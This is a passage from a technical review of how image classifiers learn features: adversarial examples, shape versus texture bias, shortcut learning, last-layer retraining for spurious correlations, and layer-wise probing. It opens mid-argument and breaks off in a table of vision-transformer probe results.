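The network in the last row scored 43.7%, against 10% for guessing. If all dogs are labelled "cat", a network that learns the visible shape will call real dogs cats and score badly on the test, so this network must have learned something from the tiny changes that also holds in normal photographs. This also explains why attacks transfer between networks, since networks trained on similar data tend to rely on the same fragile patterns.

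Ilyas and colleagues did not claim that every attack works this way. Preetum Nakkiran had already built adversarial examples that fooled one network but not other copies of it, and a new network trained on them learned nothing useful. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026), Crawford, Khanna and colleagues repeated both experiments on CIFAR-10. Training on ordinary attacks towards random classes gave 62.0% accuracy, while training on Nakkiran's kind gave 11.3%, about the same as guessing. A random flip, crop, small rotation or change of colour restored the original label for 86% of Nakkiran's kind, whereas 95% of ordinary attacks still worked after such changes.

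Crawford and colleagues estimated how common each kind is. They showed every successful attack to four other copies of the network, trained from different random starts. If the copies hardly reacted, the attack was probably exploiting a quirk of one network, which Crawford's team calls a bug. When each colour value could change by up to 3/255, about 40% of successful attacks were close to this end of the scale. At 8/255, only 0.2% were. Stronger attacks therefore seem to rely mostly on patterns that the copies share. But a shared pattern doesn't necessarily come from the data, because Stevinson and colleagues found that networks with similar overlaps also share attacks.

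Robustness seems to depend on more than the training data. Ilyas and colleagues made a set of images containing mainly the features that a robust network uses, and ordinary training on it produced some robustness. But Crawford and colleagues found that under attacks of 8/255, a network trained on such images got only 2.0% right, against 61.6% for an adversarially trained one. The network had learned fragile features again, even from the filtered images. Stevinson and colleagues argue that the same feature can be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on what its direction overlaps with.

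Both accounts can be true, and either mechanism can make a network vulnerable on its own. The cat-and-dog classifier is vulnerable even though its two features don't overlap. In the toy task of Stevinson and colleagues, every input is real evidence for its class, so there are no faint patterns to exploit, and attacks succeed only when the directions overlap.

Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, combines the accounts by proposing that adversarial training makes a network drop fragile features, which leaves fewer to store and so less superposition. Elimadi tested this on toy models with 30 strong features and 70 weak ones. Adversarial training removed exactly the 70 weak features every time, even when an ordinary model kept all 100. However, the design makes this outcome likely. Weak features never exceed 0.2, while the attacks have a total length of about 1, so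 an attack can easily overwhelm any weak feature it targets.

### Why robust networks often look more readable

Adversarially trained networks often have features that people find easier to recognise, and their gradients look more like the objects in the picture. The cat-and-dog classifier suggests why. The gradient of its score is (1, 10), so a picture of it would show mostly the faint pattern, which looks like noise to a person.

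Ilyas and colleagues analysed a model of this kind and found that adversarial training acts roughly as if every feature had extra variance. If the extra variance is 0.25, the shape feature's variance rises from 1 to 1.25 and the faint pattern's from 0.01 to 0.26. The best weight for each feature is its average divided by its variance, so the weights change from 1 and 10 to 0.8 and about 0.4. The gradient now shows mainly the shape. Feature visualisation also follows gradients, so its pictures should become clearer too.

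Gorton and Lewis instead propose that less superposition leaves neurons with fewer meanings and less noise. Bereska and colleagues doubt that this is the whole reason, because adversarial training sometimes adds features. They suggest that the training may replace unreadable shortcuts with richer features closer to what people see, but they didn't measure readability.

In both explanations, adversarial training changes the features, and that change produces both robustness and readability. Their appearing together therefore doesn't show that making a network readable would make it robust. A counterexample is a layer that stores "car" and "dog" as perpendicular directions across two neurons, so that each neuron responds to both. Rotating the directions until each lines up with a single neuron makes the neurons readable. If no ReLU acts on these neurons and the next layer's weights rotate in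 the same way, the network gives exactly the same outputs. Stevinson and colleagues proved that, in their linear networks, such a rotation also leaves the best attacks unchanged.

Some methods for making networks easier to explain also improve robustness. Bereska and colleagues mention one that penalises large gradients with respect to the input during training. But this penalty directly limits how fast the output can change as the pixels change, so it could make a network more robust even if its features were no easier to read.

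## Texture, local shape and the cues that upper layers use

A network that can assemble wheels and windows into a car may still recognize cars from local patterns alone. Training rewards correct labels, and in most photographs a headlight or a piece of tyre is enough to identify the car. Once the network uses such patterns to predict the label well, learning whether the wheels are below the windows does little to lower the training loss.

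### How far small patches go

Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, measured how well a classifier can do without using arrangement at all. They replaced many of ResNet-50's 3 × 3 convolutions with 1 × 1 convolutions, which combine feature maps but ignore neighbouring positions. This limits the top layer's receptive field to 9, 17 or 33 pixels in an image 224 pixels wide. The resulting network, a BagNet, scores each patch separately for every class and averages the scores:

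score_c = (1/N) Σ_p w_c · f(p)

Here f(p) is the list of features from patch p, w_c holds the weights for class c, and N is the number of patches. The average is the same wherever the patches are in the image. Brendel and Bethge point out that five loose wheels would therefore be stronger evidence for "bike" than a photograph of a real bike.

The network's top five answers included the correct ImageNet label 80.5% of the time with 17-pixel patches, about as often as AlexNet's, and 87.6% of the time with 33-pixel patches. The highest-scoring patches help explain this accuracy. For the tench, a large fish, they often showed fingers in front of a greenish background, because photographs of tench usually show someone holding up their catch.

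BagNets classify most of ImageNet from local evidence alone, but ordinary networks might use more than that. To test this, Brendel and Bethge scrambled photographs, destroying the overall layout but keeping the statistics of local features. VGG16's top-five accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, although people find such images much harder. However, the method preserves statistics of a network's hidden activations, which gives VGG16 an advantage over people.

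A second test covered parts of the image. Suppose covering a wheel lowers the "bicycle" score by 2 and covering the saddle lowers it by 1. In a BagNet, covering both lowers it by 3, as long as the two are far enough apart. If a network's score depended on how the parts fit together, the combined drop would differ from this sum. In VGG16, it differed very little for parts more than 30 pixels apart, even though the network's receptive field covers nearly the whole image. The difference was larger in deeper networks, so they combine evidence over larger distances.

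### Predictivity and availability

Recognising a fish by the fingers around it is an example of shortcut learning, in which a network learns a cue that works on the training data and similar test data but fails elsewhere. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes the problem in image recognition, language processing and agents that learn to act. "Shortcut" and "spurious cue" mean nearly the same thing, but "shortcut" emphasises that the cue is easy to learn.

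*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a cue's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the label in the training data, from its availability, which is how easily the network can extract it from the input. Availability may help explain why complex features mattered less than simple ones to the decisions of the ResNet-50 that Fel and colleagues studied.

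To vary the two properties separately, Hermann and colleagues created artificial data from a core feature z_c and a shortcut feature z_s:

x = α_s w_s z_s + α_c w_c z_c

Each feature tends to be positive for one class and negative for the other, and its predictivity is how often its sign gives the correct class. The w terms are random directions, and the α terms set how strongly each feature appears in the input x. An optimal classifier would correct for these strengths and weight each feature only by how well it predicts the class.

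When the core feature was right 90% of the time and the shortcut 85% of the time, but the shortcut was 64 times as strong, trained networks relied on the shortcut more than the optimal classifier did. This bias increased with depth and was larger in networks with ReLU than in those without an activation function.

Hermann and colleagues derived an approximate rule for very wide networks with one hidden layer. Let μ be the average of a feature for the positive class, measured in standard deviations. A ReLU network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product of strength α and μ, while a linear network is equally sensitive to both. Predictivities of 90% and 85% correspond to μ values of 1.28 and 1.04, so a ReLU network should be more sensitive to the shortcut once the shortcut is more than about 1.24 times as strong as the other feature. The rule predicts which feature the network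 is more sensitive to but not by how much, and the difference could be very slight near that point.

In images, a cue's availability depends partly on how many pixels it covers. Hermann and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on pictures of a circle and a square whose colours both predicted the label. The network relied too much on the larger shape's colour, even when it was less predictive than the smaller shape's. Textures and backgrounds also cover many pixels.

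They found the same problem in the Waterbirds photographs. The type of bird predicted the label 99% of the time, and they varied how often the background did. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on birds in front of the wrong background fell much further than it would have for an optimal classifier. Enlarging the bird, removing patches of background or removing the background's colour each raised accuracy on these birds.

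Outside such controlled experiments, a shortcut's availability is hard to separate from its predictiveness. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that a shortcut's measured availability rises as it becomes more predictive.

### The case for texture

The best-known evidence that networks neglect overall shape comes from Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. They used style transfer, which redraws one picture with the surface patterns of another, to give objects the wrong texture. ResNet-50 classified a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin as "Indian elephant", with a probability of 64%.

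Geirhos and colleagues made 1,280 of these cue-conflict images from 16 categories. They showed them briefly to ten people and gave them to four networks, using only source pictures that all four networks had classified correctly. The score is

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

which leaves out answers that match neither cue. People scored 95.9%, AlexNet 42.9%, GoogLeNet 31.2%, ResNet-50 22.1% and VGG16 17.2%.

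GoogLeNet, also called InceptionV1, has circuits that detect windows above wheels and heads on the correct side of necks. If the test is sound, a network can detect such arrangements even when they have little effect on its final output.

To test whether the architecture was responsible, Geirhos and colleagues redrew every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, creating Stylized-ImageNet, a dataset in which surface patterns no longer predict the label. They then trained and tested ResNet-50 and three BagNets on both the original and the stylized images.

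| Network | Top-five accuracy, photographs | Top-five accuracy, stylised images |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.9% | 79.0% |
| BagNet, 33-pixel patches | 86.4% | 48.9% |
| BagNet, 17-pixel patches | 80.3% | 29.3% |
| BagNet, 9-pixel patches | 70.0% | 10.0% |

Small patches were no longer enough to classify the images, but ResNet-50 still did fairly well, and its shape bias rose from 22% to 81%. The architecture can therefore combine evidence over long distances when the training data require it.

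### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute the original finding. They identify three flaws in the cue-conflict test:

- The textures also contain colours and pieces of shape. In one image, a boat has a "chair" texture in which parts of chairs remain visible.
- The texture fills the background as well as the object, so it covers more of the image than the shape does.
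- People answered by clicking on icons that showed the outlines of the categories, which may have encouraged them to answer by shape.

They also argue that preferring a cue is different from relying on it. A network might choose "elephant" for the cat with elephant skin and still recognise ordinary elephants after their skin has been smoothed. Burgert and colleagues therefore suppressed one cue at a time in 800 photographs and measured how much accuracy remained:

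relative accuracy = accuracy on altered images / accuracy on original images

They suppressed global shape by cutting each photograph into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffling the squares, and used a 6 × 6 grid to suppress local shape as well. They suppressed texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but mostly preserves edges, and colour by converting the image to greyscale. Twenty people took the same test, choosing from written category names instead of icons.

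| Relative accuracy without | Global shape | Local shape | Texture | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet50, standard training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet50, newer training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| ConvNeXtV2, a newer convolutional network | 95% | 65% | 93% | 97% |
| Vision transformer | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| CLIP vision transformer | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

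The 28% is hard to explain if the standard ResNet50 depends mainly on texture, because squares in the 6 × 6 grid are about 37 pixels wide, enough to preserve most of the fur or feathers inside them. Squares in the 3 × 3 grid are about 75 pixels wide and can hold a whole ear or wheel. The network kept 83% of its accuracy with these larger squares. It seems to need patterns that the smaller squares break up, but it can often do without the layout of the whole object.

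The comparison between cues is less reliable, because the alterations were not equally strong. Burgert and colleagues found that the smoothing filter leaves about half of the texture, while the 6 × 6 shuffle leaves only 18% of the shape. A stronger filter might have lowered the 80% considerably. Shuffling also creates false edges where the squares meet. Comparing different networks on the same alteration avoids some of these problems, so the difference between 28% and 62% for the two ResNet50s is better evidence than the difference between 28% and 80% for the two cues.

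The two studies disagree partly over what counts as texture. Geirhos and colleagues counted a picture of many bottles side by side as a texture, though each bottle has a shape. Some of the answers they attributed to texture could therefore reflect what Burgert and colleagues call reliance on local shape. Both studies suggest that the standard ResNet-50 depends more on local patterns than people do. The newer study mainly weakens the claim that those patterns are surface textures.

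### REFINED-BIAS

*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many cue-conflict images are hard to recognise by either shape or texture. When people named the textures, their agreement was only 0.29, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Convolutional networks choosing from all of ImageNet's labels identified the intended shape 4% of the time and the intended texture 21%. The usual score is higher because it is based on only the 16 categories in the test.

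The shape-bias formula can also give very different networks the same score. A network that recognises 8% of the shapes and 2% of the textures scores 80%, and so does one that recognises 80% and 20%. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026) notes that a network could score highly by getting a few shapes right and giving nonsense answers to everything else.

Kim and colleagues' replacement, REFINED-BIAS, contains 6,000 images that each isolate one cue. Ten categories, such as hourglasses, are recognisable by shape, and ten, such as strawberries, by texture. For each cue, the network's sensitivity is the average of 1/rank, where rank is the position of the correct label in the network's full list of answers. If the correct labels for three images rank 1st, 2nd and 10th, the sensitivity is (1 + 0.5 + 0.1)/3 = 0.53. The texture preference is then

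texture sensitivity / (shape sensitivity + texture sensitivity)

For a standard ResNet-50, this was 0.49, close to an even balance, compared with 0.77 on the cue-conflict test. But the 0.49 compares how well the network recognises hourglasses with how well it recognises strawberries. It doesn't predict which cue the network would use if both appeared in the same image.

The two tests also give different results for adversarial training, which shifts networks strongly towards shape on cue-conflict images but causes no significant change in preference on REFINED-BIAS. Kim and colleagues count this in favour of their test, because adversarial training is meant to protect against tiny changes to pixels, not to teach shape. Their reasoning is open to question, because adversarial training can reduce the weight on faint patterns, as in the cat-and-dog classifier, and this could leave shape with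 more influence.

### Parts and their arrangement

The evidence fits a hierarchy in which detectors for parts, such as ears and wheels, supply most of the information the final layer needs. ResNet-50 averages its last feature maps over all positions, which adds up the detections wherever the parts appear. The standard ResNet-50 still relies on arrangement, since it lost 17% of its accuracy when the large squares were shuffled.

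Architecture alone does not determine how much a network depends on intact local shape. The newer training method, which raised the share of accuracy ResNet50 kept without local shape from 28% to 62%, uses more varied images, stronger regularisation and more training time. Some of this gain may come from training on similarly damaged images, since Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that shuffling squares resembles some of the alterations used in modern training. Newer training is also not always enough to prevent this dependence. EfficientNet and MobileNetV3, two other convolutional networks, kept only 24% and 22% of their accuracy without local shape.

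The ordinary vision transformer, at 64%, did about as well as the better-trained ResNet50, so attention alone doesn't seem to make a network use shape more like people do. The vision transformer trained with CLIP matched people. Burgert and colleagues suggest that learning from captions favours the meaning of an image over its surface details, but they didn't separate this from the effect of CLIP's much larger training set.

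The cues a network relies on also depend on the task. Burgert and colleagues found that ResNet50 relied more on colour when trained on medical images and more on texture when trained on aerial and satellite photographs. A field or a residential area seen from above is largely a repeating pattern, so texture is a sensible cue.

The ability to recognise an object from the overall arrangement of its parts may also be separate from a preference for shape over texture. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) measured this ability in 86 networks and found that neither ImageNet accuracy nor the usual shape-bias score fully explained it.

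In *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), a test of elementary tasks, visual perception errors account for 73% of frontier models' wrong answers. The exam does not test whether reliance on local parts causes these errors.

### Does more shape bias make networks more robust?

Geirhos and colleagues argued that relying on shape makes a network more robust, because noise, rain and snow disturb textures more than outlines. They trained ResNet-50 on both ordinary and stylised photographs, then tested it on ImageNet-C. Its corruption error, measured relative to AlexNet's, fell from 76.7% to 69.3%, and it improved on 13 of the 15 corruption types, none of which were in its training data.

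Stylising photographs, however, both makes texture less useful and makes the training images more varied. Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021), in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, separated these effects by training ResNet18 on edge maps, which are line drawings extracted from photographs. They used 20 ImageNet categories and counted how many of 100 cue-conflict images each network classified by shape. All the networks scored about 87% on clean photographs.

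| Training images | Shape answers out of 100 | Accuracy on corrupted photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 11 | 64.7% |
| Stylised photographs | 34 | 77.6% |
| Edge maps | 46 | 62.0% |
| Stylised edge maps | 55 | 71.8% |
| Edge maps, then stylised photographs | 62 | 71.6% |
| Stylised edge maps blended with photographs | 22 | 79.0% |

Every network except the first also trained on ordinary photographs in a second stage. Edge maps quadrupled the number of shape answers but slightly lowered robustness, and the most robust network gave relatively few shape answers. Mummadi and colleagues conclude that the variety of styles produces the robustness and that the shape bias is mostly a by-product. Edge maps also increased shape reliance on their other measure, accuracy on shuffled squares, so the result doesn't depend only on the disputed cue-conflict images.

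In another experiment, they left the convolutions unchanged and used blurred photographs to adjust only the scale and offset of each feature map. Accuracy on blurred photographs rose from 43% to 77%. The ordinary network must already have had features that were useful for blurred images, but given them too little weight. Retraining only the last layer to reduce reliance on a cue is based on the same idea. Because the network was adjusted on the same corruption it was tested on, the result is evidence about its features but not a general defence against corrupted images.

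*Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (Gavrikov and Keuper, 2024) compared 48 ResNet-50s that differed only in their training. Networks with more shape bias were consistently less accurate on ordinary photographs. Shape bias did not predict robustness to corruptions, but among networks without adversarial training, it was moderately linked to better accuracy on sketches, paintings and other images that lack photographic textures. Among adversarially trained networks, those with a shape bias of about 50% resisted attacks best.

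This study measured shape bias with cue-conflict images, so doubts about that test also apply to the study's negative findings. When Kim and colleagues compared 32 ResNet-50s using REFINED-BIAS, the networks with higher accuracy on ordinary photographs were more sensitive to both shape and texture. This result contradicts the idea that a network must give up accuracy to use shape, but it is not direct evidence about robustness.

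Whether shape helps also depends on what the network has to distinguish. Sawada, Iwata and Okuda (2026), in *Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation*, compared a standard ResNeXt-50, a relative of ResNet-50, with a version whose convolutions cover a wider area. They retrained only the last layer for each task. The wider version did better on sketches (57.6% against 54.5%) and silhouettes (95.0% against 92.9%), but much worse on dog breeds (45.0% against 71.5%). Many breeds have similar outlines, so details of the coat may be the better cue.

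More reliance on shape can also create new weaknesses. In *The Shape of Events*, Kihara, Yasuki and Taki (2026) trained a network on ordinary photographs both to give the correct labels and to imitate a second network trained on data from event cameras. These cameras record changes in brightness and so capture mainly edges. This network classified cue-conflict images by shape more often and coped better with fine-grained noise and changes of hue, but its accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 73.9% to 69.7%. Its accuracy also dropped faster than an ordinary network's when they shuffled squares of the image or pixelated it heavily, both of which break up outlines.

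## Which layers fail when the data change

Mummadi and colleagues could repair a network's failure on blurred photographs by reweighting its existing features, but other failures need deeper repairs. When a network does badly on new data, at least one of three faults is usually present:

- The network never learned the feature that would have given the right answer.
- An early or middle layer computed the feature, but later layers compressed it away.
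- The feature reaches the top, but the last layer gives it too little weight and a less reliable cue too much.

Linear probes can tell these faults apart. The researcher freezes the network, fits a probe to each layer and compares the probes' accuracy with the network's own. The probes need labelled examples in which the spurious cue no longer predicts the label, or they will learn to use the cue too. For a network that sorts birds into two classes, made-up results might be:

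| Fault | Best probe on a middle layer | Probe on the top layer | The network itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never learned | 60% | 60% | 55% |
| Compressed away | 90% | 65% | 60% |
| Weighted wrongly | 90% | 90% | 60% |

Low scores in every layer don't prove that the feature is absent. Training a second network on data without the spurious cue helps show how high the scores could be.

### When the last layer gives features the wrong weights

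Waterbirds is the standard test for wrong weighting. Each picture combines a photograph of a bird with a separate background, and the task is to tell landbirds from waterbirds. In most training pictures the background matches the bird, and these form two groups of 3,498 and 1,057. Pictures with a mismatch, such as a duck in a forest, form two groups of only 184 and 56. A classifier that looked only at the background would therefore get 95% of the training pictures right and every mismatched one wrong. Average accuracy hides this, so researchers report the accuracy in the worst group:

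worst-group accuracy = min over g of P( ŷ = y | group g )

In *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) took a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and trained it on Waterbirds in the standard way. Its accuracy was 98.1% on average but only 74.9% in the worst group. They then froze the rest of the network and replaced the last layer with a new one trained on held-out images, with equal numbers from each group. Worst-group accuracy rose to 92.9%, slightly above the 91.4% of the best specialised training method in their comparison. Average accuracy fell to 94.2%, because the background helps with classification when the groups appear in their original proportions.

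Kirichenko and colleagues also found that the network's scores were roughly a score for the bird plus a score for the background. Suppose the last layer computes

score = 1 × bird + 1.5 × background

where each term is +1 for water and −1 for land. A duck in a forest scores 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so the network calls it a landbird. In the balanced pictures the background says nothing about the label, so the new last layer gives it a weight close to zero. The duck then scores about 1.

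To check that the bird features were really there, they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey at test time.

| Training pictures with a matching background | Worst group, normal backgrounds | Worst group, grey backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

Even the network trained without mismatches could recognise the birds once the backgrounds were removed, but it may not have learned them from Waterbirds. In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022), a ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet reached 88.2% accuracy in the worst group with only a new last layer. A larger convolutional network, pretrained on a bigger version of ImageNet with many of the same bird species, scored 94.0% without any training on Waterbirds and 94.3% with it. Waterbirds is therefore poor evidence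 about feature learning, though it is good evidence about how networks weight features.

Kirichenko and colleagues have better evidence on feature learning from networks that started from random weights. Each image had a handwritten 0 or 1 in its top half and an object that was harder to classify, such as a coat or a dress, in its bottom half. The bottom half always determined the label. When the digit also matched the label in every training image, the networks relied entirely on the digit and got 0% accuracy in the worst group. A new last layer still distinguished the coats from the dresses with high accuracy.

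#### What specialised training changes

Some training methods try to prevent reliance on spurious cues from the start. Group DRO, for example, concentrates on whichever group currently has the highest loss. Izmailov and colleagues tested whether it produces better features or only weights them better in the last layer. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 90.6% with group DRO and 68.8% with ordinary training. After they retrained the last layer of both networks, it was 90.0% for the group DRO network and 91.1% for the other. Results on their other image and text datasets were similar, so most of group DRO's advantage lay in the last layer.

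Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, trained a network with 100 hidden neurons on rows of switches. The label was whether an odd number of ten particular switches were on. The network could also use a spurious cue, whether an odd number of four other switches were on, which agreed with the label 90% of the time. The neurons split into two groups, one for each set of switches. Retraining the last layer worked mainly by shrinking the weights on the neurons that computed the spurious cue. The cue stayed readable even after the network had learned the correct rule, so a network that has stopped relying on a cue may still represent it.

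#### Where retraining the last layer falls short

Kirichenko and colleagues also tried the method on an ordinary ImageNet ResNet-50, using stylised photographs. Training the last layer on only these photographs raised the share of shape answers on cue-conflict images from 21% to 34%, compared with 81% from training the whole network.

The gap between training a new last layer and full training is even larger for corrupted images. With a mixture of ordinary and stylised photographs, a new last layer gave 31% shape answers and full training gave 35%. Accuracy on ImageNet-C rose from 39.8% to 40.7% with the new last layer and to 45.7% with full training, so most of the improvement from full training must come from changes below the last layer. This also fits Mummadi and colleagues' finding that robustness to corruption doesn't come from shape bias itself.

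Izmailov and colleagues found that retraining the last layer often did not help a network that detects collapsed lungs in X-rays. Most of the positive examples also show a chest drain, the tube that treats the condition, so the drain is an obvious spurious cue. But the researchers suspect that the last layer's original weights were already about right.

### When training doesn't learn the feature well

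In one set of two-part images, Kirichenko and colleagues put photographs of cars and trucks under the digits. When the digit predicted the label perfectly in training, a new last layer could not distinguish cars from trucks well, but it could once 1% of the training images broke the pattern. If a network already uses a perfect cue, learning a much harder feature would barely reduce its training loss.

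Imperfect cues can also delay learning. In Qiu and colleagues' experiments, the network took longer to learn the correct rule when the spurious cue was simpler or more reliable. Reliability made little difference up to a threshold, above which the delay grew suddenly. With unlimited new examples, the network eventually learned the rule perfectly even when the cue was right 99% of the time, but it ended up less accurate when examples were limited. So a network that seems to lack a feature may only need more data to learn it.

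#### Noisy core features

Real labels contain mistakes, and some objects are hard to classify even for experts. Ye, Zou and Zhang (2023), in *Freeze then Train*, found that this kind of noise can stop a network from learning the right feature properly. They call the feature that truly determines the label the core feature. In their simplified linear model, the training loss is lowest when the core feature's share of the weight is

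α = s² / (c² + s²)

where c² is the variance of the noise between the core feature and the label, and s² is the variance of the noise in the spurious feature. If c² = 1 and s² = 4, the core feature gets 80% of the weight. If the values are the other way round, it gets 20%.

A low core share causes trouble when the data change. Suppose the network has a single hidden feature, 0.2 parts core and 0.8 parts spurious, and the spurious part no longer relates to the label in the new data, so it is just noise. The new last layer can't separate the two parts because it can only scale the whole feature. Multiplying by 5 to bring the core part back to full strength also increases the noise from 0.8 to 4.

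Ye and colleagues tested this on Waterbirds by mislabeling some pictures. The background didn't match the label in 5% of training pictures throughout. They defined the groups by background only, so their scores aren't directly comparable with those of Kirichenko and colleagues.

| Wrong labels | Ordinary training, new last layer | Freeze then Train | Pretrained features only, new last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
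| 0% | 95.0% | 94.5% | 93.2% |
| 6% | 90.8% | 92.8% | 93.0% |
| 10% | 87.6% | 92.4% | 93.1% |

All the last layers learned from equally noisy labels, and accuracy hardly fell with the pretrained features, so the drop in the first column must have come from training the features on Waterbirds. When 6% or more of the labels were wrong, the features trained on Waterbirds gave lower accuracy than the pretrained ones.

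Freeze then Train, the method Ye and colleagues propose, protects some of the pretrained features. Before training, it freezes the directions along which the pretrained activations vary most, which it finds without using labels. In the main experiments, these make up a quarter of the features, and ordinary training adjusts the rest. This works well here but depends on the pretrained network already having good bird features. With 10% of the labels wrong, not training on Waterbirds at all worked slightly better.

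### When later layers compress the feature away

In *The Tunnel Effect* (2023), Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues found that deep classifiers can divide into two parts. The early layers make the classes linearly separable. The later layers, which they call the tunnel, compress the early layers' output and add little accuracy. They place the start of the tunnel at the first layer where a linear probe reaches 95% of the network's final accuracy. In a 19-layer VGG network trained on CIFAR-10, that was layer 7. In a 34-layer ResNet, it was layer 20 on CIFAR-10 and layer 29 on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes.

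Masarczyk and colleagues measured the compression by counting the directions in which a layer's activations vary noticeably, defined as the singular values of the activations' covariance matrix that exceed a thousandth of the largest one. In the tunnel this number fell to about the number of classes. The activations for images of the same class moved closer together, and the centres of different classes moved further apart.

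This does no harm to the original task. Once all the trucks are close to one point and all the cars to another, the last layer can separate them easily. But a pickup and a fire engine are now also close to the same point, so a probe has little information for telling them apart. Masarczyk and colleagues took networks trained on CIFAR-10 and tested them on ten unfamiliar categories from CIFAR-100. In most cases, probes did best on the last layer before the tunnel, and within the tunnel their accuracy fell as the number of directions fell.

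#### What makes the tunnel stronger or weaker

Those experiments used images 32 pixels wide and mostly few categories. Harun, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?*, trained 64 networks under more varied conditions and fitted 8,604 probes. For each unfamiliar dataset they calculated

share retained = 100 × (probe accuracy at the top layer) / (probe accuracy at the best layer)

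If the best layer gives 60% and the top layer 45%, the share retained is 75%. A value of 100% means there is no tunnel.

| Comparison | Share retained | Share retained after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Add random crops and flips to the training images | 64% | 78% |
| Use 11 layers instead of 17 in a VGG network | 69% | 89% |
| Remove the first two pooling steps, for 32-pixel images | 65% | 84% |

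The number of training categories mattered most for this measure. Spreading a fixed total of 10,000 images over 100 categories instead of 10 greatly weakened the tunnel. Adding more images per category had much less effect. A network that separates more categories needs to keep more distinctions. Higher resolution also helped, but it had only a small effect on the share retained.

The tunnel was strong in 39 of the 64 networks and practically absent in four. Harun and colleagues then tested eight widely used networks pretrained on the full ImageNet. Most had no tunnel, and the two ResNet-50s had weak ones. Severe compression therefore seems to affect mainly networks trained on small images from few categories.

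Networks that have tunnel layers still depend on them for accuracy. Accuracy fell sharply when Masarczyk and colleagues reset these layers to their initial weights. When Harun and colleagues replaced a network's tunnel with one from later training on different categories, accuracy on the original categories fell from 64% to 38%.

#### Classifiers on earlier layers

If the top layer has lost useful information, a classifier can use an earlier layer instead. Uselis and Oh (2025), in *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD Generalization*, compared classifiers on top and earlier layers across nine datasets. In the strictest version, the classifiers learned only from the original training data, with its spurious cues. In one of the datasets, CelebA, the task is to identify whether a person in a photograph has blond hair. Gender is the spurious cue, since blond men make up only 1% of the pictures.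 MultiCelebA is a harder variant.

| Worst-group accuracy | New classifier on the top layer | New classifier on the best earlier layer |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 79.4% | 87.1% |
| CelebA | 56.0% | 82.0% |
| MultiCelebA | 20.8% | 46.0% |

These large gains don't prove that the top layer had lost the feature. When Uselis and Oh trained the Waterbirds classifiers on data from the shifted distribution, the top layer scored 93.9% and the layer below it 94.0%, so the bird feature was just as readable at the top. The earlier layer helped by protecting the classifier against biased training data. Uselis and Oh found that in the top layer of the CelebA networks, test pictures from rare groups lay unusually far from training pictures of the same group. They suggest that the network had memorised the few rare examples it was trained on.

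Other datasets give better evidence of compression. Even when the classifiers were trained on plenty of shifted data, earlier layers of a ResNet beat the top layer by 16.8 points on coloured digits and by 6.3 points on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. The CIFAR network had learned to classify small images into ten categories, conditions under which Harun and colleagues always found a tunnel. For vision transformers, the differences on coloured digits and two corrupted datasets ranged from −0.2 to +1.3 points.

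### Layer by layer in current vision transformers

Two studies from 2026 probed vision transformers in more detail. The earlier one, *Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (Odonnat, Feofanov and colleagues, March 2026), used a single transformer with 86 million weights, pretrained on the larger version of ImageNet. On photographs of flowers, probes worked well all the way to the last layer. On images further from the training data, such as those with speckle noise, probes on the last layers did worse than probes on the middle ones. After the researchers finetuned the whole transformer on each dataset, the final layers gave the best results again.

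The March study also probed eight places inside each block. Probes usually use the running total at the block's output. On speckle noise, probes on the hidden activations between the block's two weight matrices were more accurate than probes on the output, with 63.4% against 59.8% at the best layer for each. On clean CIFAR-10 images they were less accurate, with 85.3% against 92.1%. There are four times as many hidden activations as outputs, but the extra inputs alone can't explain the advantage on noisy images, because the same values taken before the ReLU-like function gave only 59.9%.

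*Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues, 2026), the larger study, followed in November. It fitted more than 144,000 probes, nearly 90,000 of them to 15 vision models on 18 datasets. The models had between 22 million and 7 billion weights. For each model and dataset, the study measured how much more accurate a probe was at the best location than at the final block's output.

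Some probes were trained on clean CIFAR-10 images and tested on corrupted ones. As the corruption became more severe, the gain grew and the best probe location moved to earlier layers. This means earlier features change less under corruption. The later layers may still contain the information, because the probes never trained on corrupted images and may have weighted the later features wrongly.

Across all 18 datasets, the best location was still most often in the final layer, where the hidden activations usually worked better than the block's output. The figures below are averages for the 307-million-weight version of each model. AIMv2 is a model that learns partly by predicting image patches in sequence.

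| Model | Final block's output | Final block's hidden activations | Best location for each dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, trained on labels | 66.0% | 68.3% | 70.4% |
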